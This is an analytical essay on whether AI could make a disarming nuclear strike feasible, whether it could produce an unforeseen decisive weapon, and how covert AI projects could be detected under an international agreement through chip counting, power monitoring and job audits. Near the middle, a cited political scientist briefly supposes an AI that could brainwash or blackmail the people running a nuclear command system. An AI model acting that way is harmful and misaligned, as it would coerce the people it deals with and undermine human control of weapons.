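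If a sensor worked reliably out to 5 kilometres, an underwater drone carrying it at 12 kilometres an hour would sweep a strip 10 kilometres wide, covering 2,880 square kilometres a day. Searching the whole patrol area once a day would take about 100,000 such drones, roughly the number of ships at sea. Flying drones are ten times faster, so it would take about 10,000. Even then, the attacker would only know where each submarine had been at some point that day.

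AI could help track submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by steering underwater drones. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, finished in-water tests of Manta Ray, a long-range underwater drone, in 2024, but Fetter and Sankaran say that nobody has yet proved such systems can track submarines in practice. OpenAI has also raised the possibility that AI might speed up undersea science.

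Defenders can release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each submarine, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. For the side hunting submarines, placing a line of sensors across a narrow passage, such as the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, is far more practical than searching the open ocean. Such sensors threaten Chinese submarines more than American ones, which sail straight into the open ocean, but China can protect its submarines by keeping them close to home.

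Using AI to search for submarines could do harm even if it never found all of them. John Shanahan, an American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably located submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. A government that lost this confidence might put its remaining weapons on higher alert.

### Tracking mobile launchers

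Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks. If an attacker could follow every truck, these missiles would be no safer than those in silos, and probably less safe, because a truck is much easier to destroy. Pimpale points out that both countries keep most of these trucks in known garrisons in peacetime. Tracking therefore matters most once a crisis has begun and the trucks have left.

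Ordinary satellite cameras can't do this job because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran checked weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it used to be too expensive. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build.

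Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, whereas each extra satellite in the 2007 plan would have cost about $1 billion. However, Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small satellite surveys only about a hundredth of the area that a large one does. Surveying the same area would therefore take about a hundred small satellites, costing $500 million to $1 billion, so the saving is at most about half. A hundred small satellites would also pass over the same spot more often than one large one, and Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

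AI would mainly help by sorting through the images. Winter-Levy considers this a proven use of AI, since the United States already collects more data than human analysts can review. By narrowing down where a launcher might be, AI could greatly reduce the number of warheads needed to destroy it.

An AI searching for missile launchers would have to be extraordinarily accurate, because there are so many other vehicles. If there were a million other vehicles for every launcher, a system that mistook 0.01% of them for launchers would produce 100 false targets for each real one. When testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles, an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence.

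Defenders have cheap ways to make tracking harder. Lalwani suggests covering roads with netting and building decoy launchers. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a missile truck that looked like an ordinary lorry, and nobody could have told the two apart even in a perfect photograph. Researchers have shown that small changes to an image can fool a recognition system, even when the person making them has never seen how the system works. Pimpale agrees that defenders could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, which is one reason he thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime.

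### Missile defence

Pimpale considers missile defence essential to any disarming attack, because some weapons will almost certainly survive the first strike. He puts the current American defence against long-range missiles at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor's success were independent of the others, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each warhead but would run out of interceptors after 11. The chance of stopping all 11 would be 63%. Russia and China each have hundreds of warheads and can send decoys with them.

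The United States is now pursuing a much larger system called Golden Dome. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, but rivals have strong reasons to hide the data that such software would need, or to corrupt it by staging misleading missile tests. Pimpale focuses more on cost. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender always has to spend more than the attacker. That would reverse if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

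That example needs a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts in a 2026 article that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten. A tenfold fall would only bring the price of an interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and a state that had to fire several at each warhead and decoy would still spend more than the attacker. Building the roughly 100,000 space-based interceptors he has in mind would also take years. Rivals would see the launches and could respond with more missiles and decoys, or with weapons that avoid the defence, such as Russia's underwater drone Poseidon.

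### Cyber attacks on command systems

A state can't retaliate if its orders never arrive. An intruder who blocked or delayed those orders might give an attacker time to destroy more weapons on the ground. In the 1990s the Pentagon found an electronic back door that outsiders could have used to send launch orders to American missile submarines.

Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and also the hardest to assess. Pimpale points to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that has found flaws in software. He thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but says an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay it, or to make its operators doubt what they see. Defenders will almost certainly use AI too, and Winter-Levy says it is unclear whether they or attackers will gain more.

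An attacker would probably need to keep its access to the rival's network for some time, and the longer it stayed, the more it would risk discovery. During a crisis, the rival could mistake even ordinary spying for the start of a first strike.

An AI model that can break into a simulated network might still fail against a real nuclear command system. The United States alone uses more than 150 systems for nuclear command, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and parts of a command network may not use digital technology. A government could practise on a copy of a rival's network, but Winter-Levy notes that the copy would only be as good as the government's knowledge of the real network, which is a closely guarded secret. A tester can also reset a simulation after a failed attempt, but a failed attack on the real network could alert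 the rival.

Redundancy makes an attack harder still. If orders could travel by five channels and an intruder had a 90% chance of blocking each one, the chance of blocking all five would be 59%, assuming the channels fail independently. If they all ran the same software, a single flaw might disable every one of them, so Winter-Levy expects governments to use different software on different channels.

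Even cutting off a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. Russia inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter. According to Pimpale, it can give officers in a bunker the authority to launch if they lose contact with the leadership.

The war in Ukraine suggests that a successful hack may not stay useful for long. Just before the 2022 invasion, Russia disabled modems that Ukraine used for satellite communications, but Ukraine's forces kept fighting. More than 100 cyber attacks on satellite systems followed, none of them as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran suspect that the best cyber attacks may only work once, when nobody expects them. They doubt that hacking would tempt a state to start a nuclear war, but think a state that had already decided to attack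 might use it to improve its chances.

### How many weapons would survive?

An attack can succeed against nearly every target and still be a disaster for the attacker. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, independently of the others. On average 10 weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. At 99%, an average of 2 survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

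Missile defence would improve the attacker's odds. If the attacker destroyed 95% of the weapons and could also shoot down 90% of the survivors, an average of one would get through, and the chance that none did would be 37%. This calculation treats each weapon as a single warhead, so it overstates the attacker's chances where missiles carry several.

In reality the failures are seldom independent. An attacker would probably use the same software and intelligence to find every launcher, and a single plan to hit them all at once. A decoy that fools the software in one place will probably fool it elsewhere, and a single leak could alert all the defenders.

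Shared failures make both complete success and complete disaster more likely for the attacker, even if the average number of surviving weapons stays the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attacker's tracking system works, and the attack then has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon. There is a 10% chance that the defender has fooled the system, and the chance of destroying each weapon then falls to 59%. The average number of survivors is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises from 1 in 29,000 to about 12%, and there is a 10% chance that about 82 survive.

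The attacker would struggle to find out beforehand whether its system worked. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize this point, which is perhaps their best argument. A state can test a missile or a radar by itself, but it can't rehearse an attack on all of a rival's submarines, trucks and silos without appearing to start a war. The rival may also hide its best decoys until it needs them. Lalwani asks us to imagine officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. The president would have to risk the country on the system's own estimate of its accuracy, and the Air Force's experiment shows how badly wrong such an estimate can be.

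Analysts disagree about whether an attack would need to be perfect. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that even a 95% effective first strike wouldn't change the geopolitical stakes. Most academics agree that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. The US government has long taken a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy calls this a political question rather than a technological one. The disagreement matters a great deal for AI because AI is much more likely to reduce the number of surviving weapons than to bring it to zero.

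### Could an AI lead make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale mainly argues that physics doesn't rule out a disarming strike. He thinks countries already know how to build radar satellites, space-based interceptors and more accurate missiles, but can't build enough of them because they cost too much or take too long. If AI did most of the design, testing paperwork and management, a country could afford them all. He estimates that this form of breakout would take two to five years once the country had a sufficient AI lead.

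Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but he published the full argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, independently in his own newsletter. He calls the analysis qualitative because much of the information needed for a quantitative one is secret. His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace and can do most programming and routine office work, and that armed forces and their suppliers have adopted it. Only the United States and China could attempt such a strike, and one of them is well ahead of the other. He mostly leaves out Britain, France and the smaller nuclear powers, although he recognises that an attacker might have to disarm a rival's allies too.

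His assumption about software doesn't require very fast progress. Based on tests by the research group METR, he says that AI models in 2026 can complete hour-long tasks 80% of the time, and he expects them to manage tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. Going from one hour to three eight-hour working days is about 4.6 doublings, which would take a little over two years if task length doubled every six months, and less than five years even if it doubled once a year.

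Pimpale's case for lower costs is weaker. He cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and development and 21–22% on administration and sales. The remaining 31–51% goes on manufacturing and launches. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut these remaining costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale thinks many of them would fall too, because the price of a component includes its own design and testing. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about specialised electronics, but his argument is less plausible for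 fuel, metal and launches.

Physical tests would also limit how fast a country could move, as Pimpale acknowledges. If half of a ten-year programme consists of building and testing hardware, an AI that finished everything else instantly would still leave five years of work.

The size of the AI lead may matter most. Pimpale doesn't say how large it would have to be, but he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI well before the end of a two-to-five-year programme, and could use it to build countermeasures. Pimpale expects the lead to grow, because better AI would help its owner develop the next generation faster and because governments would keep their methods more secret. Most of the rest of his argument depends on the lead growing.

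Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. They expect the rivals to keep up in most cases, because a state doesn't need the best AI to drive its launchers faster or build decoys. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That seems plausible for software, but less so for submarines in deep water, where the attacker has to overcome physical limits as well as the rival's engineering.

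Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast progress in AI could make a rival's weapons temporarily vulnerable. But they expect that generals would still need time to test new systems and change their plans, and that leaders would hesitate to attack. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders didn't want to be seen as the aggressor and doubted that the public would accept an attack.

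Some of these preparations would be easier to notice than others. Rivals could watch thousands of new satellites and interceptors going into orbit, although Pimpale thinks an attacker might disguise some as civilian projects. But they might not notice if a state got much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects. A government that feared this had happened might order its launchers to drive faster or let junior officers launch missiles. Winter-Levy warns that such precautions would raise the risk of an accident, and a government might take them even if its rival had made no breakthrough.

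## Could AI produce a decisive weapon that nobody has listed?

A treaty could at least name the known routes to a disarming strike, such as submarine detectors and missile defences. Some writers expect AI to go beyond these and produce a "wonder weapon", which would become available suddenly and is said to give its owner a decisive military advantage.

Mitre (2025) of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, might cause five national security problems. The testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put wonder weapons first and gave the example of a cyber attack so thorough that the victim couldn't launch one in return.

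### A century of weapons in a decade

The argument for an unforeseen decisive weapon starts with the pace of research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine that the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had all been made within ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an acceleration on this scale is more likely than not once AI systems can match human researchers.

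Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, who interviewed senior national security experts for *AI and International Security* (2026), applied the same idea to submarines. They ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the science would reach the level that navies would otherwise expect in about 2130. The last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but the science would already be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They offer this as an illustration and don't predict when anything like it might happen.

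Speed matters because rivals need time to notice a new weapon, understand it and counter it. A country that takes five years to do this is normally five years behind. If its rival is advancing ten times faster, the country falls the equivalent of 50 years behind, and the rival may have moved on to another weapon by the time the country can counter the first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares such a lead to the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner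 expects superintelligence to produce "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine", though he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most contests but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a country with a "strategic monopoly" would be free of that fear. Others call the second level a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

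In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain such an advantage. Its supporters also assume that whoever owns the AI will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to do much of the work people do now without giving anyone a radically new military capability.

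Most of the weapons in these accounts are already on somebody's list. Hendrycks and colleagues name cyberweapons, electromagnetic pulse devices, drones, missile defences and a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, and add that some superweapons may be "unknown unknowns". Pruet and colleagues' table of disruptive advances covers stealth coatings, undersea sensors, codebreaking and batteries, and scientists are already working on all of them.

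Demanding an example of a weapon that nobody has thought of would be unfair. Pruet and colleagues point out that quantum codebreaking, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and generative AI all came as surprises, but they call it an open question whether AI can make discoveries like these. Without examples, the claim that AI could produce such a weapon depends on how much AI speeds up research and how much of the work of making a weapon is research.

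### From an idea to a weapon in use

AI could, for example, help produce a submarine detector based on a new superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. Superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic sensors, but they must be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Scientists are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough. Such a detector is already a known possibility, but a physical weapon based on an unknown principle would have to go through the same steps.

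| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Reading the literature and calculating which materials might work | Very little, if the existing data are good enough |
| Experiment | Choosing the most informative samples to make | Making the samples and measuring them |
| Prototype | Designing the sensor and its cooling system | Building it, finding faults and rebuilding it |
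| Test | Planning trials and analysing the recordings | Trials at sea, in different depths and seasons |
| Production | Designing factories and running robots | Building the factories and making thousands of sensors |
| Deployment | Writing manuals and planning patrols | Training crews and changing how the navy works |
| Use | Simulating an attack | Persuading leaders to rely on a system that nobody has tried in war |

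The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much it can shorten a programme. If a programme takes T years, thinking accounts for a share f of that time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the programme will take T × (1 − f + f/s) years. In the earlier example, T is 10 and f is 0.5, so instant thinking still leaves five years of work. Thinking ten times faster cuts the programme to five and a half years, so even a far more capable AI could save at most another six months. A century of progress in a decade would require finishing the programme in one year. Even with instant thinking, that would be possible only if thinking made up at least 90% of the original programme or if building and testing sped up too.

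Real programmes often take longer. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes a fast route for new American weapons that is supposed to take five years. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO found that some programmes on the fast route had started with technologies that weren't ready. A weapon based on an unknown principle would be even further from ready.

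But development could take less than those 12 years. GAO blames part of the delay on a system that often rewards spending money over delivering weapons, and notes that leading companies work faster by improving their products in short cycles. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb about three years after it became an army programme. A government that believed it had found a decisive weapon would presumably work about as fast, with AI doing much of the design and planning. It therefore seems possible to develop a moderately complex physical weapon in a few years, but not in a few months.

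The Gulf War comparison leaves out most of these steps. The coalition's advantage in 1991 came from equipment its forces had already bought, tested and trained with. A country whose AI has just designed the weapons of 2050 has only the designs, and its army is still using today's weapons.

### Weapons that need little hardware

Physical bottlenecks offer much less protection against a weapon that is mostly software or mathematics. In 1994 mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a large quantum computer break widely used encryption. Nobody could build such a computer, so governments had years to prepare, and in 2015 the US standards institute announced a competition to find replacement codes. If an AI found a way to break encryption with ordinary computers, the AI's owner could start reading a rival's messages almost at once.

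The owner might also be able to keep the discovery secret. Pruet and colleagues recall that British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, which now underpins secure communication online, and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. They also worry that AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre while outsiders observe almost nothing. In 1942 Georgy Flerov inferred that there was an American bomb project because physicists had stopped publishing relevant work in journals, but AI systems that had never published anything would give outsiders no such clue.

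Better planning might also give an advantage without any new equipment. Pruet and colleagues describe traps, moves that look attractive unless a planner looks far enough ahead. If one side can reliably plan ten decisions ahead and the other only six, the first can set traps that the second can't see. A small improvement in AI might then have a sudden effect, because looking one decision further could reveal a whole class of traps.

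In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon suggests asking what even a superintelligence couldn't do. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between plans of attack, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. AI also can't reliably predict events that depend on countless interactions it can't observe, such as whether a war will turn nuclear. A government can keep its nuclear command system off outside networks, but Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system.

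These limits are useful because they apply even to weapons that nobody has described. A new way of finding submarines, however it worked, could not reveal a patrol route that the captain will choose at random tomorrow. But the limits are loose, as Fearon himself says. They don't rule out a new kind of codebreaking or sensor, and a weapon can be very damaging without predicting the future.

Fearon also objects to letting people attribute any power they like to AI, which he compares to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in which players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if an AI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. He is right that such an argument can't guide policy, but neither can the assumption that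 a weapon can't exist because nobody can describe it.

### What AI has done in science so far

Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the case for AI substantially advancing science was getting stronger, but that there were very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project it. They contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science by making good predictions from wrong theories.

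The most striking progress has been in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems written to test AI systems. The best system solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version by September 2026. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs a computer could check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, according to The Next Web.

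This is good evidence that AI can shorten the first step in fields where a computer can check the answer. It has some bearing on codebreaking, which is also mathematics, although most new theorems have nothing to do with codes. It doesn't show that AI can find a new physical effect, because a sensor, unlike a proof, needs a laboratory.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the case is better evidence that AI can build on other people's work than that it can make discoveries without it. An AI that can build on existing work could still help a weapons laboratory, which has plenty of unpublished findings.

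Hong and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work, a randomised trial with novices and AI models from mid-2025. They found no significant benefit on the trial's main outcome, which fits the view that practical skill is a separate bottleneck from knowledge. But the trial could have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year old. It also tested novices, whereas a state looking for a new weapon would employ experts.

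None of these cases involves a weapon, and none comes close to testing the whole path from idea to deployment. Evidence about weapons would also be hard to get, because a state that used AI to find a new military principle would probably keep it secret.

### Power through ordinary improvements

Many security analysts expect AI to change the balance of power without any single decisive weapon. Mitre told the senators that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing armed forces that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

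Fearon explains why adoption is slow. Even if AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, someone would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about training, command and supply. People in different parts of the organisation want different things and hide what they know from each other. A more intelligent adviser can help with this, but it can't remove their disagreements.

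In *The Path of Most Resistance*, published by Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, Dumbacher (2025) describes AGI as an information technology, closer to the internet or radio than to the atomic bomb. She thinks it could cause strategic surprise only if armed forces built it into their weapons and other capabilities, as when the Stuxnet computer attack damaged Iranian centrifuges. She expects its sharpest effects to come through information, such as a fake video that misleads a president's staff, or a public that no longer knows which sources to trust. She also expects rivals to respond, and points to the fibre-optic cables that armies now use to guide drones in Ukraine.

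Dumbacher may underrate what information can do by itself. A state that read a rival's secret messages for a year could change the outcome of a war without any new weapon, but it would still need forces able to act on what it learned.

The Gulf War fits this view rather well. Aschenbrenner himself attributes the coalition's victory to guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. None of these was a wonder weapon, but together they were decisive. An army could therefore lose badly to a rival with AI even if it could understand each of the rival's inventions. An arms-control treaty aimed only at dramatic breakthroughs would miss this kind of combined advantage.

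But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Fearon thinks a general technological lead isn't enough to conquer a state that has them. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. An invader with better drones, sensors and factories would still face that danger unless it could stop nearly all the weapons. Even a perfect missile defence might not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the invader's cities. Fearon concludes that a decisive wonder weapon isn't likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more about AI helping terrorists and other small groups to obtain weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves.

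### Could enough research overcome the bottlenecks?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the need for experiments and equipment will slow progress, but think a large enough research effort would make up for it. They use a standard economic model in which technology's growth rate equals α × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the amount of research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β at 2.4 because the easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more effort.

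In this model, making technology advance ten times faster takes an immediate 21.5-fold increase in research effort, since 10^(1/0.75) is about 21.5. Effort then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up the pace as discoveries get harder, for a total increase of about 600-fold over a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively forecast that AI research effort will grow fivefold each year after it matches human effort, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which leaves a very large margin for delays.

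To allow for laboratories and physical labour, they treat research as a mixture of 70% thinking and 30% physical inputs. The initial increase then has to be about 80-fold, still far below their forecast. But this version of the model assumes that more thinking can always make up for less equipment. It implies that scientists with a thousandth of their equipment could keep up the same pace by doing about 19 times as much thinking. That might be possible in computational biology, but it is hard to believe for sea trials.

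A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a less optimistic model, in which extra researchers eventually do little but wait for experiments that must happen one after another. In this model, ten million times more research effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for discoveries getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often experiments have to wait for each other, which data on AI's test scores cannot settle.

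They also reply that AI could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning the experiments that remain. They add that progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance by a century or more even if particle physics made no progress. This argument works for the economy, but a weapon needs all its parts. If its software is a century ahead and its batteries only five years ahead, the batteries will still limit its range.

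Robots could eventually speed up the building as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse say a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. In one of their examples, automated factories use most of their capacity to build more factories, and their number doubles about every two and a half years, so a tenfold increase would take about eight years. They think growth could become much faster. They cite fruit flies, which can double their total mass in less than a week, as proof that complex machinery can copy itself quickly, but no one has built industrial machines that do anything similar.

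The reply is strongest over a long period. A country that kept a large lead in AI for ten or twenty years and expanded its industry throughout could probably build things its rivals hadn't thought of. With a lead of a few months, it would have to rely on software or on new uses of hardware it already owned.

Whether rivals wait to see an advantage also depends on how suddenly it would arrive. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which more computing power improves AI gradually with one in which it produces abrupt jumps. If progress is gradual, a country that is behind has little reason to attack, since it would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If progress comes in jumps, it may prefer to sabotage the leading country's AI before the next one. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, emphasises that this choice depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or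 not they are right. A government could therefore bomb a rival's data centres to prevent a weapon that the rival could not have built.

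## How much could a secret AI project achieve under an agreement, and would it be found?

If governments agreed to limit AI, each would worry that the others were running covert projects, meaning AI development programmes hidden from the other parties to the agreement. Analysts can plan for such projects, unlike weapons nobody has thought of, because they can estimate how many chips a project might have, how much progress it could make with them, and what signs it would leave.

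The most detailed public estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo released in July 2026. It describes Plan A, a course of action they recommend, in which the United States and China put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that both can monitor, make their AI research public, and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

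Like most such proposals, Plan A relies heavily on monitoring compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, identifies compute as one of the most promising things to check, partly because advanced AI needs so much of it. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike algorithms, which a person can memorise and take elsewhere.

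### Four ways to cheat

A state could keep undeclared AI chips or use declared chips for forbidden work. It could also learn other people's algorithms, or steal a finished model and avoid the cost of training one.

A covert project would probably use both secret and monitored computing clusters. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes violators who test their ideas on a small secret cluster and then want a much larger, monitored one to train a model. Inspectors who had missed the small cluster could still catch the project when it tried to use the larger one.

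Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify limits on AI research.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Investigators need a lead or a willing source |
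| Declared companies and laboratories | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code reviews, monitoring of chip factories | Most can't reveal a project that nobody declared |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code and of what users ask models to do | They cover only the chips that inspectors know about |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for algorithms and models | They slow a covert project down but don't show whether one exists |

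Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last row, aren't verification in the usual sense, but Scher includes them because they would make other countries more confident. He also warns that some mechanisms may be undesirable, and that governments could abuse the more intrusive ones to suppress dissent or legitimate research.

### Counting chips and tracing sales

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could keep track of known chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in.

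The other way is for each chip to prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Manufacturers would need to make chips that resist tampering.

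To find chips missing from the inventory, inspectors would compare it with the records of the companies that make and sell chips. This is easier for AI chips than for most goods because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, can make them. Scher and Thiergart think that following chips through this supply chain would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because scattered data centres are getting better at working together.

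Smugglers have already evaded US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates with 90% confidence that they brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of those 660,000, and the rest is Epoch's estimate of undetected smuggling.

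Trade records can reveal some of this traffic. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total. C4ADS used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named, so the true volume is almost certainly higher.

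Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to cheating on an agreement, because China never accepted the American export controls and has no duty to help enforce them. Under Plan A, China would open its chip factories to foreign inspectors. This would help a great deal with tracking new chips, but less with tracking those already in the country, whose buyers may have left few records.

### Looking for power, buildings and people at work

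Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the needs of 27 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at 7.4 gigawatts, or about 274 watts each. At that rate, 500,000 H100e would need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. The estimate must assume newer chips that do the same work with less electricity, because an actual H100 can draw up to 700 watts. Half a million H100s could therefore draw 350 megawatts before cooling.

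Satellites can detect construction, power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat, and analysts can compare a region's electricity supply with what its known industries should use. But factories and ordinary data centres produce many of the same signs. In *AI 2040*, the covert Chinese project sits under a hydroelectric dam, where there is plenty of power and a good reason for heavy construction. Analysts can narrow down where to look, but usually someone has to go inside to find out what a building is for.

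Scher proposes international search warrants, possibly approved by a judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. No member has ever used this right. Governments might be just as reluctant under an AI agreement, since a search that found nothing would embarrass the government that requested it and could lead the other country to demand a search in return.

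### Checking what declared chips are doing

Most declared chips would be doing permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish this from training a forbidden model, without relying on the owner's word.

Inspectors could ask the data centre to keep a register of its jobs, then rerun a random sample to check whether the results match. If they checked 0.1% of the jobs, they would have a 63% chance of catching a data centre that had run 1,000 forbidden jobs, and a 99% chance if it had run 5,000. So a small sample can reveal large-scale cheating, much as random visits to missile bases could under New START. But the jobs contain commercial and military secrets, so both sides would have to trust the computers that rerun them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

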